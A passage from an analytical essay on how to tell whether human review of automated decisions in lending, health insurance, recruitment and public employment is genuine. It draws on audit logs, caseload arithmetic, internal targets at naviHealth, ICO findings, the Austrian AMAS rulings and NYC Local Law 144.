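The bank will probably say that its staff are quicker because they see these files every day. Research cited in the Utah study gives this some support, showing that people read familiar types of document much faster, but the study also cites evidence that comprehension falls as speed rises. The simplest answer is to let the bank nominate one of its best reviewers as a tester. People may also work more slowly when they know that someone is timing them. A claimant can allow for this by counting only reviews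 that took less than half the minimum, which will barely weaken her case if most reviews lasted a few seconds.

A tested minimum review time also makes caseloads easier to interpret. At 70 seconds each, 300 simple files take five hours and 50 minutes, so the employee who closed 300 in a day could have reviewed them all. If each file needed six minutes, the reviews would take 30 hours and could not have been done in a day.

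An organisation can use the same calculation to decide how many reviewers to hire. If a bank's system recommends 2,400 refusals a day and each takes at least six minutes to review, the bank needs 240 hours of reviewing a day, or 40 reviewers spending six hours each. With only ten reviewers, it can properly review at most a quarter of the refusals.

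## What logs, instructions and incentives show

Timestamps can show that a reviewer had too little time to read a file. If she had enough time, the parties still need evidence of how she used it. Some of that evidence may be in the audit log, and the rest is in the instructions, targets and screens that the organisation gave her.

### What a useful log contains

Many logs record little more than a decision, a user name and a time. The table compares a fuller log entry with an almost empty one, for two imaginary loan applications. In both cases, the bank's reviewer agreed with the scoring model's recommendation to refuse the loan.

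| What the log records | Good entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation as the reviewer saw it | Refuse, score 41 out of 100, main factor a missed payment in March | Refuse |
| What she opened | Application, payslips and credit report, then the March and April bank statements | Summary page |
| Her view before seeing the recommendation | Approve, income covers the repayments | None |
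| Decision | Refuse | Refuse (already selected on the screen) |
| Reasons | "April statement shows rent up by €400. Repayments no longer affordable." | "File reviewed, agree with score." |
| Times | Opened 09:12:05, recommendation shown 09:16:52, decided 09:21:30 | Opened 14:02:11, decided 14:02:19 |
| Reviewer | Staff number 2207 | Shared account, "Credit team 3" |
| Versions | Model 5.2, screen 3.1, instructions of 4 May | Not recorded |

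In the good entry, the system hid the model's recommendation while the reviewer read the file, and she initially thought the bank should lend. When she saw that the model recommended refusal, she opened two more documents and found a rent increase that was not among the reasons given for the recommendation. She then decided against lending because of the increase. Anyone can check the April statement to see whether the rent went up by €400, even if a sceptic suspects that she deferred to the recommendation and then looked for an excuse.

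The empty entry gives the bank almost nothing to rely on, though it doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the file, since the reviewer may have read a paper copy. The reviewer's reason would fit any refused application, and the bank may not know whom to call as a witness because the account was shared.

The early view is probably the most useful item in the table, because an override rate doesn't detect reviewers who form an opinion and then drop it. Suppose a reviewer's early view differs from the model's in 80 of 1,000 files, and she keeps to it in four. Her override rate is 0.4%, but the log records that she changed her mind 76 times. Some of those changes will have been right. She was probably reconsidering the case if she usually opened another document before switching, and probably deferring to the score if she usually switched within two seconds of seeing it. Recording an early view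 takes time, so a bank might ask for it only in a randomly chosen 10% of files.

A record of what reviewers opened can also settle arguments about whether the software influenced them. Reviewers at CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, could see the software's recommendations when they refused care. While the Senate's investigations subcommittee was preparing its report on insurers, CVS said it had not directed reviewers to read those recommendations. A log could show how many reviewers opened them.

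### When to trust a log

A log is most convincing when the system records each event as it happens. A reviewer who adds a note three weeks later, after the customer has complained, may be honest, but she already knows what the bank needs to prove. The US Supreme Court refused to rely on such after-the-fact explanations in *Overton Park*. The system should therefore store both the time of the decision and the time she typed her reasons.

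Later editing is harder to rule out, because the organisation controls its own log. One protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing a single character of the text produces a different code. The system calculates the code for each entry from that entry and the code before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If each log entry carries a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, anyone who alters an entry leaves it with a code that no longer matches. An administrator with full control could recalculate that code and every later one, so the organisation should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider, such as its auditor. The codes can then prove that nobody has changed the entries since the last deposit, but not that the entries were true when written. A reviewer could have typed "read all documents" without reading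 them. A claimant without technical help can ask who had permission to edit or delete entries, and whether the system recorded each time they did so.

Numbered log entries make deletions visible, since a jump from 8,112 to 8,140 means 27 entries are missing. An outage or a move to new software can cause a gap, but it should affect everyone using the system at the time. A gap that covers only one reviewer's refusals needs a better explanation. Investigators can also compare the log with records that the reviewing team does not control, such as phone bills.

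Organisations have good grounds to standardise their wording. Identical reasons across many cases look suspicious, but there is nothing wrong with them if they are true of every patient. In 2019 a lead medical director at Humana, another large insurer, revised its templates for refusing hospital care and called the changes "important for denial purposes". PSI found that the changes generally made the letters clearer and stated the official criteria accurately.

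A later change to Humana's templates is more troubling. Some templates for long-term acute care hospitals mentioned hospice, which is care for people who are dying. In June 2022 Humana's reviewers decided to use that wording only when it applied to the patient, which suggests that some earlier letters may have included it when it did not.

The best test of a repeated reason is to compare it with the files. If 50 applicants were refused for "income below minimum" and 12 of them earned more than the minimum, nobody checked the reason properly in those 12 cases. The log should also record whether the reviewer typed the reason, chose it from a list or accepted text drafted by software, because varied wording is no longer good evidence that a person wrote it.

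Some organisations require reviewers to give reasons only when they disagree with the automated recommendation, as the Polish employment offices did. If a bank had this rule and its staff changed six of 1,000 recommendations, it could produce detailed explanations for those six but none for the other 994, including the decision to refuse the applicant's loan.

### What the EU AI Act will require

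The EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory, but less than would be needed to settle a dispute about human review. The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for credit assessment and recruitment. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.

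The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article does not expressly require a credit system to record who reviewed a refusal, so a system without that record could apparently comply. A regulator might argue, however, that nobody can monitor such a system properly without that information.

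*Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other EU or national law can change the period, and banks must keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a claimant could ask for evidence of each.

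Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a legal dispute. If a bank rejects an applicant in January and she consults a lawyer in August, the log may no longer exist. The bank might then struggle to show that it complied with the GDPR, but she would still have lost her best evidence.

The duty to keep logs is also limited to those the AI system generates. If the reviewer works in a separate case management program, the AI system's log may end when the system sends the score, before the review begins.

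None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amended *Article 113* postpones the whole group of rules that contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The 2027 date applies to credit assessment and employment, according to the National Law Review.

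Even an organisation that intends to comply may have trouble producing a log. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that most mid-market companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. An investigator can test this by asking for one complete log from five months ago.

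### naviHealth's targets

Internal instructions are often stronger evidence than logs. A log entry concerns one case, whereas an instruction can affect every case a team handles. Managers also usually write instructions before any dispute begins, for staff to follow, so they have less reason to make the instructions look good. If managers told reviewers to follow the software, the organisation will find it hard to claim that the reviewers were free to disagree.

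The best-known example is the instructions at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for STAT, obtained documents that set targets for its case managers (UnitedHealth also calls them care coordinators). Case managers had to keep patients' nursing home stays within 3% of the length the nH Predict algorithm projected in 2022, and within less than 1% in 2023.

naviHealth calculated the difference across all of a case manager's patients. If the program projected 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days between them. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. Days saved on those patients could therefore offset longer stays by others.

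The limit still left little room for judgement. One case manager had 27 patients, and nH Predict projected 17 days for one of them. If it had projected 17 days for all 27, the total would have been 459 days, and a 1% limit would have allowed fewer than five extra days across all of them. Giving one patient an extra week would then have exceeded the limit unless others left earlier than projected.

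A target this tight penalises honest judgement even if the program is right on average. Suppose, for illustration, that the stays patients need vary around the projections with a standard deviation of eight days. For 27 patients, the standard deviation of the total would be about 42 days, or 9% of 459. A case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would miss the 1% target about 46% of the time.

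#### How naviHealth enforced them

Case managers had to log their conversations with patients and nursing homes, and managers audited these logs. A presentation to staff showed their monthly performance against the 1% target. Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers pushed back when they tried to extend a stay, and questioned whether those who tried repeatedly needed retraining.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth put her on a performance plan and fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her firing alone does not show how naviHealth treated people who missed only the length-of-stay goal.

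A training document included a reply staff could use when a nursing home thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave. They could explain that the projection came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" Asking this presumes that the projection is correct until someone proves otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with an open-minded review.

#### The company's reply

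UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors make every decision to refuse care, using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson added that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. According to the company, supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed the target, and the training document was meant to help get evidence from nursing homes.

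This reply has some merit, since an overall target allows exceptions for individuals and case managers cannot refuse care themselves. But they collected the medical records, ran the program and decided whether to recommend a denial or ask for more time, so pressure on them could change what reached the doctor. Lynch and the other case managers said most of their requests for longer stays failed. In 2021 a supervisor told staff that a doctor who kept overruling them "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was unaware of such complaints and that it trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

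A claimant would still need to know what targets the doctors had. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has ordered UnitedHealth to produce records, including those on the doctors' performance and pay.

#### What the Senate found

PSI cites STAT's reporting for the targets, so the Senate investigation does not independently confirm them. Its own documents concern other matters. Minutes of a UnitedHealthcare committee from April 2021 record that tests of an automated authorisation model had led to faster handling and more refusals. According to the minutes, refusals rose because the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. The model may have helped reviewers find that evidence or encouraged them to refuse.

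According to notes attached to a January 2022 presentation, a coordinator uses nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. It is unclear who wrote the notes, and UnitedHealthcare told PSI that they were wrong if they implied that the program decided admissions.

The investigators also found that UnitedHealthcare's refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% of requests in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022. The targets concerned how long patients stayed after admission, so they cannot directly explain that increase. The dates are also uncertain. UnitedHealth told the court that it started using nH Predict in July 2019, but PSI treats 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. The company may have moved its plans over in stages. Anyone comparing refusals before and after the change needs to know which patients it affected and when.

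naviHealth also had rules that limited its staff's power to approve care. Until November 2023, they could not approve nursing-facility care for most people who already lived in a nursing home. They had to send those requests to a doctor, and two current or former employees said that the doctors usually refused. naviHealth rejected that description and said the cases needed a doctor because they were complex. It also said that it did not know its denial rates, which makes its objection less convincing. A job description that called these employees "clinical reviewers" would not reveal the rule, but a copy of the instruction would.

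### How incentives and screens discourage disagreement

An organisation can discourage disagreement without disciplining anyone, by making it slow or awkward. Suppose a bank employee has to finish 80 files in six hours. She needs four minutes to read each one, which leaves 40 minutes. Agreeing with the model takes a single click, while disagreeing takes another eight minutes because she must write a justification and get her supervisor's approval. She can disagree five times and still meet her quota. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, she finds eight errors and has to leave three of them uncorrected or work late. This can happen even if the bank's policy allows her to change any recommendation.

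An employee who needs a supervisor's approval to override the model must spend time on the request and expose her judgement to her boss, whereas nobody may ever notice if she wrongly agrees with the model. Review can still be meaningful under this rule, since the screeners in Allegheny County caught wrong scores under a similar one. A bank may also have good reason to check overrides, because many are mistaken. The numbers of requests and approvals would show how the rule works in practice. If supervisors rejected nearly every request, the reviewers had little real authority. A fairer system would have supervisors also check a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the model.

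Performance measures can put pressure on doctors too. In January 2022 a senior employee at CVS listed goals that included how often staff referred cases to doctors. The employee's boss replied that the aim was to reduce only "unnecessary" referrals. PSI interprets the reply as tying the success of the effort to reduce referrals to the doctors' denial rates. On that reading, a doctor who approved many of the referred cases would make the referrals look unnecessary.

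CVS also planned to create a review team and judge it partly by how much it reduced stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities. The plan depended on the success of an analytics programme that CVS ended in 2023, so it is evidence of what managers wanted, not of how anyone reviewed cases.

Training can influence reviewers even when they have no target to meet. In November and December 2021, more than 120 Humana reviewers attended each of two sessions on requests for long-term acute care hospitals. The correct answer in both sessions was to refuse, and the December slides stressed how expensive these hospitals were. Humana's denial rate for these requests was about 14% below its 2019 level in 2021 and 7% above it in 2022.

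The timing suggests the training had an effect but does not prove it. The sessions used commonly accepted criteria, other Humana training included cases where approval was right, and the pandemic had lowered denial rates in the meantime. Better evidence may exist, because Humana polled the reviewers before and after each presentation. A claimant who obtained both polls could see how many reviewers changed their answers.

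The design of the screen can have a similar effect. If "Refuse" is already selected when the reviewer opens a file, she needs an extra step to disagree and may hardly notice that she has made a choice. The log is also weaker evidence, because pressing "Next" without thinking produces the same entry as a considered refusal. With an empty field, she has to enter a decision herself, although she can still copy the recommendation above it.

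It is worth asking for old versions of the review screen and the dates they changed. Suppose a bank removed the pre-selected answer on 1 June, and the override rate rose from 0.6% to 3% within a week. If the model and the mix of files stayed the same, the old screen had probably made reviewers less likely to override the model.

### Does detailed logging become surveillance?

A log of which documents a reviewer opened also lets her employer see how she works. Managers could use it to rank staff or push them to go faster. Reviewers who feel watched may protect themselves by opening every document for a few seconds, reusing safe phrases, and agreeing with the machine because nobody is blamed for following it. These habits would make the review worse but make it look more thorough in the log.

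This worry has some support from the Polish employment offices, where staff rarely made changes that the system would record, and from naviHealth's audits of logged conversations.

In both organisations, however, the record exposed staff mainly when they disagreed with the software. Reviewers who disagree are no longer singled out if the log requires the same detail for agreement and disagreement, and managers check both. The organisation can also keep the log away from line managers, replace names with codes, and identify a reviewer only when someone disputes a case or there is a specific sign of misconduct. It needs to know what the reviewer did in the case file, which does not require recording her keystrokes or filming her at her desk. Reviewers also have data protection rights, as the Finnish bank case confirmed.

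An employer can easily break a promise not to use logs for performance ratings, so staff should check the promise against the actual rules on pay and discipline. An AI system that the employer uses to evaluate reviewers may itself be high-risk under the AI Act. If it is, the European Commission's text of Article 26 will require the employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

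A detailed log can also protect the reviewer. When a customer sues, the organisation may say that its policy required independent judgement and blame the reviewer for ignoring it. She could answer with a log showing that she handled 300 files a day, that the system pre-selected an answer, and that a supervisor rejected every request to disagree with it.

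## Why policies and records do not settle the question

When someone questions a human review, the organisation usually answers with documents. In the case of the refused loan applicant, the bank might produce an impact assessment, a written procedure, the reviewer's training certificate and job description, and the reasons the reviewer recorded. This is documentation-based compliance, in which an organisation relies on policies, assessments and records without measuring what its staff do. The documents may all be authentic without settling whether the review was genuine, because the bank wrote most of them before it received the application.

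### What each document shows

| Document | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | What the bank planned, which risks it knew about, and when | Whether the process still works as described |
| Written procedure | What managers told reviewers to do | Whether reviewers had time to do it, and did |
| Training certificate | That the reviewer took a course before she decided the case | What the course covered, and whether she could apply it |
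| Role description | Her formal power to change a recommendation | Whether she could use that power without a penalty |
| Recorded reasons | What somebody entered about this applicant | Whether the reasons led to the decision or came afterwards |

Only the recorded reasons concern the applicant's own case. Specific reasons can be the best evidence in the file, but reasons the reviewer pasted in can be close to worthless.

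The other four types of evidence are better at showing that a review was not genuine than at showing that it was. A procedure that gives reviewers no way to change a result is strong evidence against the bank, while one that gives them full discretion shows only that a genuine review was possible. A certificate dated 3 June does not help prove that a refusal dated 20 May was genuinely reviewed.

Comparing the documents with each other also helps. For example, the bank might assume in its impact assessment that five reviewers will each check 60 files a day, while the staff rota for the week of the refusal lists only two reviewers. If 300 files still came in each day, each reviewer had 150 to check. The bank would struggle to argue that this was a comfortable caseload, because it had itself planned for 60.

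### Employers who thought people were deciding

Good recent evidence of a gap between paper and practice comes from British recruitment. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which the regulator published on 31 March 2026, draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. (Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment* puts the number at 37.)

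Most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, they generally required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select by hand who would progress. The ICO concluded that in practice the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

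In one ICO case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated.

In that example, the training record and the log entry showing that a person rejected the candidate are both accurate. The employer could also produce thoughtful notes on the green candidates, because somebody did consider them. A rejected applicant should therefore ask for the records of other candidates given the same colour, since notes on the successful candidates show only that the manager knew how to do a review.

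This behaviour is unsurprising given how long review would take. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending three minutes on each of the 9,900 unsuccessful applications would take 495 hours, or about 13 weeks' work for one full-time employee. Employers buy these tools largely to save that time. The ICO found that the tension between efficiency and review was most noticeable when employers were rejecting people.

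The report was not an audit or an investigation. It names no employers and uses "most" and "many" instead of counts. The employers chose to take part, so the worst ones may have stayed away. The ICO studied organisations' processes, not the outcomes for candidates, so it was inferring what managers did with low scores. I trust the finding that employers misjudge their own tools more than any estimate of how many do.

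A wrong label can distort official statistics too. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that these systems keep some human involvement. Its recruitment findings, published the same month, give good reason to doubt that inference.

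Surveys that ask organisations about their own checks have the same weakness. In one that the ICO cites, 84% of businesses using AI said they checked its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. In another, run by a company that sells background checks, 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The figures don't contradict each other, because the surveys covered different groups, but neither survey shows what the checks involved.

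### What the ICO wants on file

According to the ICO's *DPIAs*, employers should use the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to describe each stage at which AI processes personal data, including any solely automated decisions with significant effects. They should also explain any margins of error that may affect fairness, and record how many people's data the system uses and what those people would expect.

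Several of the employers had no DPIA because they had not realised they needed one. Many of the others left the risk section unfinished or wrote that there were no risks. Most of the DPIAs with gaps in that section were signed anyway, with no recorded advice from the data protection officer. In one case study, a single member of the legal team wrote, reviewed and approved the DPIA, mostly by answering yes or no.

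Another case study concerns an employer whose chatbot interviewed candidates and whose software then decided whom to invite. The form asked whether this was automated decision-making under Article 22, and the employer wrote "unsure". It rated the remaining risk "very high", did nothing to reduce it, and did not consult the ICO, although it should have. The "unsure" answer would badly damage the employer's case and help a claimant or regulator. Some employers did much better, setting out specific risks, the safeguards against them, and technical details from the supplier.

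Even an excellent DPIA covers the system as a whole, whereas the ICO's draft guidance requires review of every decision, not spot checks. According to the recruitment report, employers must either ensure that a person meaningfully reviews each decision about each candidate, or accept that software makes the decisions and provide the legal safeguards. An employer that chooses review needs evidence from individual files, including rejections. The second option may be easier for many employers, since the ICO found that they already had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision.

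Employers often begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and use software to remove anyone who answers no. The ICO leaves this kind of filter outside these rules because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the person, which the ICO does not count as a decision. This exemption is sensible for the right to work, but it tempts employers to rewrite preferences as requirements. An investigator should therefore check whether everyone eventually hired met the supposed requirement.

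According to the latest information, the guidance is still a draft. The ICO published it on the same day as the recruitment report, and Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* gives 29 May 2026 as the end of the consultation. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expects the final version later in 2026, before the statutory code. It is worth checking for a newer version before citing the text in a dispute.

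### The Austrian rule that counsellors decide

Austrian courts spent five years considering how much a written instruction proves. From 2016, the Austrian employment service, AMS, developed a statistical model called AMAS to estimate each jobseeker's chances of finding work. It used ten kinds of data, including age, sex, education, health and caring duties, and sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances, which affected what help they could get. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the low group could use 90–95% of the support measures but not expensive specialist training.

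The AMS planned to make its counsellors use AMAS from January 2021. Under its federal guideline, counsellors were to discuss the result with the jobseeker, record any disagreement, and make the final assessment themselves.

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from the planned starting date unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis. The authority's reasons appear in a later judgment of the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11*, 2023). The authority accepted that the guideline gave counsellors the last word, but considered it an internal instruction that did not bind the AMS and nobody could review. It also thought some counsellors might rely on the score alone. Counselling sessions had become shorter, which made that more likely.

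The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that the guideline did bind every AMS office, and that such clear instructions left no reason to think the decisions were automated. The court would not consider whether counsellors routinely copied the score anyway, which it treated as a separate question about how well the AMS prevented misuse. On this reasoning, an organisation could prove that reviews take place by showing that it had instructed staff to carry them out.

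The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set the ruling aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It accepted that instructions and training might show that counsellors did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but said they did not rule out that the score largely determined which group a person ended up in. Under SCHUFA, that could make the score itself an automated decision. The lower court had made no findings on what other factors counsellors considered or how much weight those factors had, so the Supreme Administrative Court told it to hold a hearing. Whether the score was an automated decision mattered because the court found nothing in the employment service's statute that would permit one.

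On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, this time with more detail about how the system worked. According to PPC Land, it relied on these points:

- a personal interview came before every assessment;
- counsellors learned in training to look for things the model ignored, such as debts and housing;
- the software could not overwrite a counsellor's correction;
- each regional office had someone to check results that a counsellor doubted;
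- offices monitored counsellors' changes, so they could step in if someone routinely accepted the score.

The authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation. The court saw no indication that AMS counsellors would do so despite the guidelines and controls.

This ruling is much better than the 2020 one, since several of those points concern what counsellors could actually do. The monitoring matters most, because its results could have shown whether the interviews and training had any effect. A pilot had begun at the end of 2018, so the obvious question is how often its counsellors changed the score, especially as Polish counsellors hardly ever used a similar power.

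That evidence probably no longer exists. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban forced the AMS to delete everything connected with AMAS in the autumn of 2020, though this is hard to reconcile with PPC Land's statement that a voluntary pilot continued. The court was therefore judging a plan for human review more than a record of it, which made the burden of proof important. The court looked for indications that counsellors would ignore their instructions and found none, in effect leaving the authority to prove that they would.

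The AMS gained little from winning. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said the deletion had destroyed almost all of an innovation worth about €2.5 million, and that the service would not revive it. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal. Kopf's complaint about the cost is fair. A limited trial in which both sides could count the counsellors' changes would have been cheaper than five years of argument about a guideline.

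### New York City's self-classified employers

The Austrian authority knew that the AMS had an algorithm, but New York City's Local Law 144 leaves organisations to decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, the law has required an employer that screens people for a job in the city with an "automated employment decision tool" to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. According to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), the penalty for a first violation is $500.

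The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly: the employer must rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with the CV and the interview therefore has no obligations to candidates under this law, and nobody checks that claim in advance.

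In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers. They found bias audits at 18, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates at 13. The lack of a posted audit does not prove that the other 373 broke the law. Some presumably used no such tool, some used one but decided that a person was really making the choice, and some ignored their duties. An outsider cannot tell these employers apart, which is what the paper's title refers to. An employer unsure of its legal position also has a reason not to post an audit, because one showing a racial disparity could help someone sue it for discrimination.

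The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was not much better at telling them apart. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one.

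DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the December 2025 audit called the enforcement "ineffective". An enforcement agency most needs to find employers that do not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, but the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble in those cases.

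The 17 breaches are potential rather than proven, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the city. The comparison with the department's single finding is still damning, because a closer review found many more problems. The department has promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Neither step changes the definition that lets an employer fall outside the law by describing its recruiters as the real decision-makers.

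### Symbolic compliance

A theory by the sociologist Lauren Edelman explains much of this. In *Working Law* (2016), a book about American employment discrimination, Edelman notes that civil rights laws are vague about what an employer has to do. Employers respond by creating visible structures, such as a written policy, a training course or a complaints office. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend these to each other until they become standard. Judges then begin to treat having them as evidence of fair treatment, so companies end up shaping the law they are supposed to follow. Edelman calls structures "symbolic" when they signal attention to the law, whether or not they change anything.

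Some evidence supports the last step. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues, 2011) analysed a representative sample of federal discrimination rulings over 35 years and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures without examining whether they worked. Judges did so most when the plaintiffs had little clout.

"Meaningful human involvement" is about as vague as "discrimination", and it has given rise to the same structures. The Federal Administrative Court's first AMAS ruling is close to a textbook case of judicial deference to them, since it inferred the counsellors' independence from the guideline that prescribed it. But the Supreme Administrative Court refused to defer, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded by Uber's protocols when Uber could not explain its reviewers' qualifications. These two European judgments suggest that courts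 can decline to defer once someone points out the missing facts, though they can't refute a theory about American employment law.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies prescribe, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer every objection to an algorithm by saying that a person has the final say. If the decision turns out badly, the agency can blame that person and keep using the software.

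If Green is right, a perfect file on human review may do harm, because it reassures a court about a tool that nobody should be using. Green's argument depends heavily on the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. That holds in many of the experiments, but the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did notice faulty scores. Oversight seems to work for some tools and some reviewers, and an agency can't know in advance whether its own are among them.

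Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then approve or reject the agency's plan. Agencies would still write documents, but the documents would have to contain results on how well the oversight works.

### What documents are good for

One argument for paperwork is that it assigns responsibility. A signed assessment identifies who decided that one reviewer could handle 60 files a day, and that person can be questioned. Research in Edelman's field suggests that assigning responsibility has practical value. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Training and evaluating managers did least to increase the share of women and Black employees in management, while making particular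 people or committees responsible produced the broadest gains. Human review is a different problem, but I expect a training certificate to be weak evidence there too, and the appointment of a named person responsible for reporting override rates to be stronger evidence.

Documents also make later inspection possible. An investigator working two years after a decision cannot watch the reviewer at work, but can compare what the organisation promised with its logs. False promises are easier to detect when they are specific. The claim that "a credit officer opens the bank statements before every refusal" is false if the log shows one refusal in which nobody opened them, whereas almost any log is compatible with the claim that "appropriate human oversight is in place".

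An honest document can also prove what an organisation knew. The employer that rated its own risk "very high" and carried on would struggle to describe the breach as an innocent mistake, which would help an EU regulator prove the intention or negligence it needs for a fine. But lawyers know this and may advise their clients to write as little as possible. Rules that list what an assessment must contain, such as the GDPR's, limit how far an organisation can follow that advice.

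The last argument for documentation is that a missing record is evidence that no real review took place. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a real review leaves a record. Suppose reviewers at a bank write a specific note in 95% of the cases they properly consider and in 20% of those they just click through. A missing note is then 16 times as likely after an empty review as after a real one (80% against 5%), while a note is less than five times as likely after a real review as after an empty one (95% against 20%).

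If the bank had never asked reviewers for notes, careful reviewers might write one in only 10% of cases and careless reviewers might never write one. A missing note would then be almost as likely after a real review (90%) as after an empty one (100%), so it would be only weak evidence for the applicant. She should therefore find out what the bank's rules and normal practice were before relying on a missing note. If software now drafts a note for every case, a note is equally likely after either kind of review and is no longer evidence of either.

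## How to test the review itself and weigh the whole file

A bank can hold complete notes and logs for reviews that nobody did properly, so a more direct approach is to test whether its reviewers notice when the software is wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of test with a checklist, where an auditor ticks off items such as training and a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it with reviewers who catch nothing. A test shows whether they catch errors, but it needs people who know how to run studies, and the result may not apply to a different task. The paper suggests testing when a checklist leaves the answer unclear, which it usually will in a dispute over whether a review was genuine.

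The tester has to know which recommendations were wrong, because a reviewer can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, calls the first error over-reliance and the second under-reliance.

### Blind re-review of a random sample

For the bank, a blind re-review of past decisions would have five steps:

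1. Write down what counts as a wrong recommendation before anyone opens a file. The ICO's *Human review* also asks organisations to set the sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rate in a test plan.
2. Draw files at random from all the recommendations in a fixed period, with separate samples of approvals and refusals, because reviewers may neglect the refusals, like the hiring managers in the ICO's report.
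3. Remove the score, the recommendation, the reviewer's notes and the letter to the customer.
4. Have two qualified people decide each file separately, using only what the bank knew at the time, and a third settle any disagreement.
5. Compare their decisions with the recommendations and with the bank's final decisions.

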